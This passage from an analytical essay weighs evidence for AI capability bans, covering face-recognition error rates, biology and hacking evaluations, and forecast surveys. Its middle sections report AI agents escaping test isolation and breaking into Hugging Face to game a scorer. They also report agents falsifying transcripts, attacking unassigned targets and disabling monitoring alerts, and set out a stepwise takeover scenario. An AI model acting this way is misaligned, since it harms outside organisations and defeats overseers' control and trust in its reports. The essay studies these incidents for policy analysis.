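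The criticism that AI systems often don't work as claimed can also weaken the case for a capability ban. Someone who thinks companies routinely exaggerate what AI can do has a reason to doubt their predictions of superintelligence as well. But a system can be both unreliable and powerful. A model that finds serious software flaws in only one attempt out of ten would be too unreliable for many jobs, but it may still be dangerous when used to break into computer systems, because it can try again.

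### False alarms in a large crowd

Critics of face recognition often calculate its harm from test results. In a hypothetical example, police cameras scan 1,000,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The software recognises 90% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

Suppose software scans a million passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted, and flags 90% of the wanted people and 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 10 × 0.9 = 9 wanted people and wrongly flags 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, others. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 alerts are right. The software is wrong about only one innocent passer-by in a thousand, but innocent people so vastly outnumber wanted ones that an officer who receives an alert should assume it is false.

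The result depends heavily on the assumptions. POST, the British Parliament's research office, reports that 10 of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, or 0.0003% of all faces scanned. The table applies this 0.0003% rate to the same invented crowd, then applies the original rate to a crowd with more wanted people.

| Wanted people per million | False-alarm rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
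|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

A false-alarm rate from a laboratory is a weak basis for criticising a police force that has measured a much lower rate on the street. London's rate depends on its software, its cameras and the matching threshold it chose, so a force that sets a lower threshold to catch more suspects cannot cite it as its own. The rate also does not measure how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

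When police use facial recognition to search for a suspect after a crime, every candidate the software returns is wrong if the culprit's photo is not in the database. Robert Dillon made this point in his complaint, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Police arrested Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant 300 miles from his home, after the software reported a 93% match. That score measures how similar two faces look, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit. In a database of 40 million photos, many innocent people will resemble any given suspect.

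These calculations predict harm to people the police have not yet stopped. Reliability critics who use them therefore rely on anticipated harm, as advocates of a superintelligence ban do, but a police force can test the critics' prediction within days by counting its false alerts.

### What a clean record proves

Defenders of a technology often answer predictions of harm by saying that nothing has gone wrong. A police representative quoted in Computer Weekly said that live face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. Such a record is more reassuring the more chances there were for something to go wrong.

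The space shuttle shows how to work this out. The fleet completed 24 flights before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. If each flight had the same chance p of disaster, and the flights were independent, the chance of 24 successes in a row was (1 − p)^24. The usual 95% standard rules out any p for which so long a run of successes would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

**(1 − p)^24 = 0.05**

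This gives p ≈ 0.117, so the clean record of 24 flights was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, about 1.5%. But NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, as the physicist Richard Feynman reported after the disaster, and 24 flights were far too few to support that figure.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* records that cameras at the port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days and raised no alerts. Dividing 3 by 2,038 gives about 0.15%, so the Holyhead record is compatible with the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the invented example, which would produce about 1,000 wrong alerts in a crowd of a million. The statement about South Wales may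 rest on far more scans, but nobody can calculate the limit without knowing how many.

The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. In December 2025 the association that represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales responded to the test of the national database by saying there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone, but called this "more by luck than design" (Gould, 2026, *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*). In January 2026 police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, an Asian man, after a match, and held him for nine hours. Forces did not keep proper records of their searches, so there may have been earlier cases that nobody connected with the software.

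A long record becomes less informative when the system changes. In police facial recognition, a new version of the software, a larger watchlist or a lower threshold can change the error rate, and the old scans are then evidence about a system the police no longer use. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a year without a disaster may be several short records, each of a different model.

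Showing that failures are rare requires a very long record. A police force would need about three million scans without a false alert to rule out a false-alert rate above one in a million at the same 95% standard, and a large force can complete that many in a year. The shuttle would have had to fly about 300,000 times without a loss to support NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. If a single failure could kill everyone, nobody could safely collect such a record, so evidence that the system is safe would have to come from elsewhere.

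## Capability tests and the agent incidents of 2026

Laboratory tests can show what an AI system is able to do before it harms anyone. In 2026 researchers published detailed tests of two abilities that proposals for capability bans often mention: helping people make biological weapons and breaking into computer networks. AI agents also broke into real networks that year, so researchers can now compare the hacking tests with actual incidents.

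### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Some researchers therefore fear that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such coaching helps in a physical laboratory.

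The trial had 153 participants with hardly any laboratory experience, divided at random into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

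Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that at the observed rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

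In a more sensitive analysis that pooled all the tasks, people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from language models lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The language-model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

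The trial is an unusually direct measure of marginal risk, because the comparison group had everything except the language models. It gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that an attacker with a recipe still needs practical skill. An advocate of a ban can answer that the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025 and that developers have replaced them several times since. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

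The trial also differed from a real attack. The work was easier because the participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials. But they were beginners working alone, and the trial provides little evidence of how much a language model would help a team that included a trained biologist.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder, and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

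Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But even three successes are enough to show that a model can take over such a network. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or different tools.

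The institute also tested models on separate expert-level hacking problems. No model could solve any of them before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73%.

These results establish a hazard, but estimating the risk also requires knowing who can use the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets defend themselves. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute's caveat that the researchers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. The networks were vulnerable, so the tests do not show what would happen at a company whose staff notice an intruder and respond.

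Later tests examined whether a model would attack without instructions. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the runs, all of them simulated, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For a catastrophic-risk advocate, unassigned attacks are more worrying than success at an assigned one, because they don't require a malicious user. The tests do not show how often the released model would do the same with its filters on.

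### How companies decide that a model is dangerous

AI companies already act on such tests under rules they have written for themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in an area such as cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. Staff test the model, an internal group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

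Anthropic has a similar system, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card, published in February 2026.

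This standard places the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. In Manson's terms, the knowledge condition is very easy to meet, because failing to rule out a capability is enough. The remedy is comparatively mild, since Anthropic and OpenAI released the models with added protections.

OpenAI restricted Astra but did not ban it when the model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the company's own rules. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra was at that level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. Two days later it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

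OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two separate reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the intrusion into another company's systems in July 2026 and the capabilities of the forthcoming Astra. The first is a documented incident, and the second is anticipated harm.

Critics who want legislatures to wait for victims cannot easily call it unscientific to act on anticipated harm, because AI developers do so themselves. They can argue that a voluntary safeguard is less burdensome than a ban and easier to reverse, but being easier to reverse also makes it less protective. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor.

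Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the judgement itself, though an outside expert might agree with the result.

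### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and had escaped the environment meant to isolate them.

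OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

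Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data when it published the disclosure. OpenAI says its own customers' data was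 not affected.

These findings have limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and mostly studied a single week in July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

### Other breaches

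OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That total includes only runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would expect about 43 affected runs. A small rate is less reassuring when companies can run hundreds of thousands of tests and each failure reaches somebody else's systems.

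An OpenAI agent was doing research when it reached non-public files through Australia's Medicare website, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations 19 times while being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The institute discovered the breaches on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

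OpenAI's own review went on for months. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some cases were break-ins, and others were what OpenAI calls agent spam, material that agents post on other people's websites and that someone then has to clean up. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and test data to outside services, and it removed users' images from hosting sites.

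### Harm that happened and harm that did not

Hugging Face suffered a documented harm, since it lost control of private code and credentials and the cause is known. So did the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, although the harm may have been slight if the intruders did nothing after they got in. The evidence of harm to individuals is thinner than the evidence for these companies and institutions. The clearest candidates are the users whose images OpenAI had to remove, and possibly people in Spain. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a report that an AI agent had reached personal data.

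The OECD's incident monitor separates harms from warnings in much the same way. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies OpenAI's warning as a hazard because no one had yet been harmed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that a malfunction led to actual unauthorised access. Software writes the monitor's explanations, so they are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for settling a disputed case.

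The intrusion into Hugging Face was also a near miss. Agents with that much access might have altered models that thousands of other organisations download. But the agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and changing public models would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

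Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had learned little of use. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. The lack of a worse outcome is therefore much less reassuring than it would have been if a well-designed barrier had stopped the agents.

### Learning from near misses in aviation and nuclear power

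Airlines learned the value of sharing reports of minor events from a crash in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The system therefore gives people who know about a near miss a reason to disclose it.

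The nuclear industry had a similar experience. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread an instrument and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at 9% of full power and they recognised the problem in time, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions. The company had still not sent any by March 1979, when the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island at nearly full power and melted part of the core.

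The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calculates how close each serious event came to damaging a reactor core. In a simplified example, an accident happens only if three independent barriers fail, and their chances of failing are 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50. The chance that all three fail is

**1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000**

If the first two safeguards fail and only the third prevents an accident, the chance of an accident in that event was 1/50, or 2%. Ten such events would amount to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 expected accidents, with about an 18% chance of at least one. A regulator can therefore learn about the risk from a record that contains no accidents.

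Small incidents help predict large ones only if both have the same causes. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies inferred that they could prevent disasters by reducing minor injuries. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving record of minor injuries before an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so the improvement was little evidence that the risk of an explosion had fallen.

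The regulator also has to know which barriers remain and how likely they are to fail. Engineers can list and test the pumps and valves that protect a reactor core. Nobody has a comparable list of the barriers between an agent hacking a company and an AI killing everyone, and some people doubt that the latter is possible.

Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that the barriers fail independently, and would understate the danger if one weakness could defeat several of them. The agents at OpenAI shared what they found, so a method one agent discovered was soon available to hundreds of others. A company that counted each agent's isolation as a separate safeguard would have badly underestimated the danger.

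At OpenAI, small events did predict a large one within weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the communication was, and the company restarted its tests. Days later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. As at Davis-Besse, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

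In September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI decides what to investigate and disclose, whereas under the aviation reporting system a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline. The scheme is therefore closer to United warning its own pilots, although OpenAI publishes its warnings for other companies to read.

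According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish the sequence of events and to ask whether particular training caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The answers would help show whether one incident predicts another.

The security company Manifold has collected 59 reported incidents in which agents did harmful things their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and that only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but the delays and incomplete accounts would matter even if there were fewer incidents.

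### Lost control or poor security

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thinks that talk of AI acting on its own takes pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he says in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. On this interpretation, OpenAI instructed powerful hacking tools to hack and did not isolate them properly. The remedy would be better isolation during tests and liability for companies that neglect it, rather than a ban on the models.

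Anthropic's incidents fit Cools's reading well, since misconfigured test environments gave the models internet access. ITPro writes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. Most people would have called it negligence if the same software had escaped from a university because someone left a connection open.

Another expert in the same KTVU report, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, stresses how little direction the agents needed, calling the intrusion "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in hacking. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment (a model's pursuit of the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though their recorded reasoning identified it as unethical and outside their task.

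Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the incident with cases from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or looked up its answers. Against that background, she writes, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- Agents have begun to cooperate in large numbers on long projects that nobody assigned to them.
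- Another jump of the same size could motivate them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within six months.
- More capable models could join the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
- Companies, governments and armies could come to depend on the compromised systems, and the agents could then seize power.

Only the first step rests on documented events, and each of the later, predicted steps could fail. There is no scale for measuring partial progress toward a takeover. Agents trying to stay hidden for months would face different obstacles from agents trying to get a better score by the end of the week. Cotra acknowledges that the documented agents made little effort to be stealthy, but argues that later ones could easily make more.

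Cotra also doubts that another warning this clear will come in time, because later agents may hide better and companies may play down what they find. If she is right, a year without reported incidents would be weak evidence that agents are safe.

If poor isolation was the main cause of the escapes, they should become rare once companies fix it. If the agents' behaviour was the main cause, more capable agents should keep finding ways around better barriers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security alone will not be enough.

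Events in the following months somewhat support the second prediction. On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stricter safeguards, an agent in a training run again got past restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a system that monitors them. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company listed no outside victims and did not yet have a satisfying explanation. But OpenAI was still building its new safeguards that autumn, so someone who blames poor security can argue that nobody has yet tried good security for long enough.

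Weak isolation and agents that ignored the limits of their task probably both contributed to the incident at OpenAI. Fixing either one would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. A legislator more concerned about weak isolation has reason to regulate how companies test their models, while one more concerned about the agents' behavior has reason to forbid systems that can defeat the available barriers. That ban would cover some existing agents. Extending it to superintelligence also requires assuming that isolation and alignment will not improve as fast as the agents do.

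## Forecasts and surveys

Researchers ask people to estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because neither a list of victims nor a laboratory test can provide it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Under the expected-value rule described earlier, a 10% chance would justify drastic measures if lawmakers could rely on the number.

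### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of forecasting events a few months or years ahead. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

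The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for long-range questions they paid people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that someone who expects others to think carefully can best predict their answers by thinking carefully too.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The expert figure comes from only 29 people, a quarter of whom gave 0.25% or less and another quarter 12% or more.

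Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. A legislator therefore cannot use the groups' past accuracy to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

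### Forecasts of when

Newer surveys ask both when AI will reach some level of ability and whether it will cause a catastrophe. People easily confuse these questions, but someone can expect very capable AI within five years and also expect it to be safe.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system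 exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

Short-term forecasts of this kind can be checked. The panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, so AI had made most of the predicted progress with more than seven months left. This suggests that the experts underestimated the speed of progress in software, but it is not direct evidence about whether faster systems would kill anyone.

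### Forecasts of catastrophe

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert on its panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

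AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so they reflect opinion from well before that year's agent incidents. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the 1,489 answers to the latest round's extinction question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

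| Survey | Outcome | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament, 2022** | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| **Tournament, 2022** | Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| **AI Impacts, 2023** | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 5% |
| **AI Impacts, December 2024** | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers | 10% |
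| **Expert panel, 2026, slow progress** | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Experts | 2% |
| **Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress** | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Experts | 10% |

The rows measure different outcomes. A world in which everyone survives but machines hold all the power would count only in the AI Impacts surveys, and a plague that killed a billion people would count only for the 2026 panel.

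The results also depend on who responds, and only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey did. If the other nine tenths would all have answered below 1%, the true median would be below 1%, and the replies cannot rule this out. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* on the survey's method that critics underestimate how robust the survey is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can affect results. People who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the same question before the talk, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023, though the event survey worded the question slightly differently and took place more than two years later.

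The format of a question can matter even more. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two answers must be very wrong. The hypothetical ban described earlier was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.2%, so the median respondent would support it when asked for a percentage and oppose it when asked for odds. Experts used to thinking about small probabilities might be more consistent than these members of the public.

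A low forecast may also assume that governments will act. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of catastrophe without a ban and 1% with one, and considers a ban 60% likely. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%. Someone who quotes 4.6% as the danger without a ban understates it by more than half. Some members of the 2026 panel reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before 10% of humanity could die. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

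The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If they are right, a legislature that waits for documented harm will probably see some, though a much worse disaster could come first.

### The case against using the numbers

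Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not restrict AI based on estimates of existential risk. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom must give them reasons, and an estimate is not a reason unless someone can explain where it came from. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

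To estimate a driver's risk, an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes support a forecast of an event that has never happened. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

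Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can hide a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%.

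F is the better forecaster, but their scores will hardly differ. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event whose true probability q is below 1%, G's expected penalty exceeds F's by

**(0.01 − q)²**

This is at most 0.0001, and only one event in a hundred is that unlikely. Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is about one part in three million, while luck moves individual scores by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, F would need about a hundred million.

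These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects their scores differently. If both forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. An auditor could also look only at the rare events. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, the calculation used earlier for the space shuttle would rule out an average rate of 1%, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. Gross exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than it appears from the example. But a good record on 300 coups and earthquakes would still not show that someone can forecast human extinction, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious objection.

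Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers and may also be more inclined to think it could go terribly wrong. They also object to reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, because participants in a future tournament could repeat the published medians.

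They consider some forecasts useful, such as those of AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effect on jobs, where events will show who was right. Narayanan also co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the expert panel. For extinction, they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, an approach they develop in their 2026 essay on resilience.

### What unreliable numbers can still do

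Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper with Karger and later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities make forecasts anyway. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast, but readers will interpret the word differently. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "very unlikely", their answers varied widely.

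Hickman also thinks numbers help people find out why they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They discuss how those estimates would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who gave such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who gave it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

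The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that such an attack would cause extinction imply a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. This is a flaw in the example, but it supports Hickman's larger point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

She cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can help without an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade by the end of 2022. By 11 February 2022 their estimate was about 70%, although Al Jazeera had published an article two days earlier arguing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. The case shows that a crowd can weigh conflicting news well, but it does have an obvious reference class, since countries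 have invaded their neighbours many times. Narayanan and Kapoor also already accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events.

Another objection concerns their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. One reader commented beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate this risk reliably, the effect of restrictions on it is also uncertain. Hickman likewise asks how much restrictions would increase it.

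Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. This principle about freedom is a reason to permit AI development while the evidence is poor, but it is not evidence that development is safe. Their further claim that restrictions would make matters worse needs its own evidence, and the lack of a reference class is just as much of a problem there.

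### Belief and plausibility

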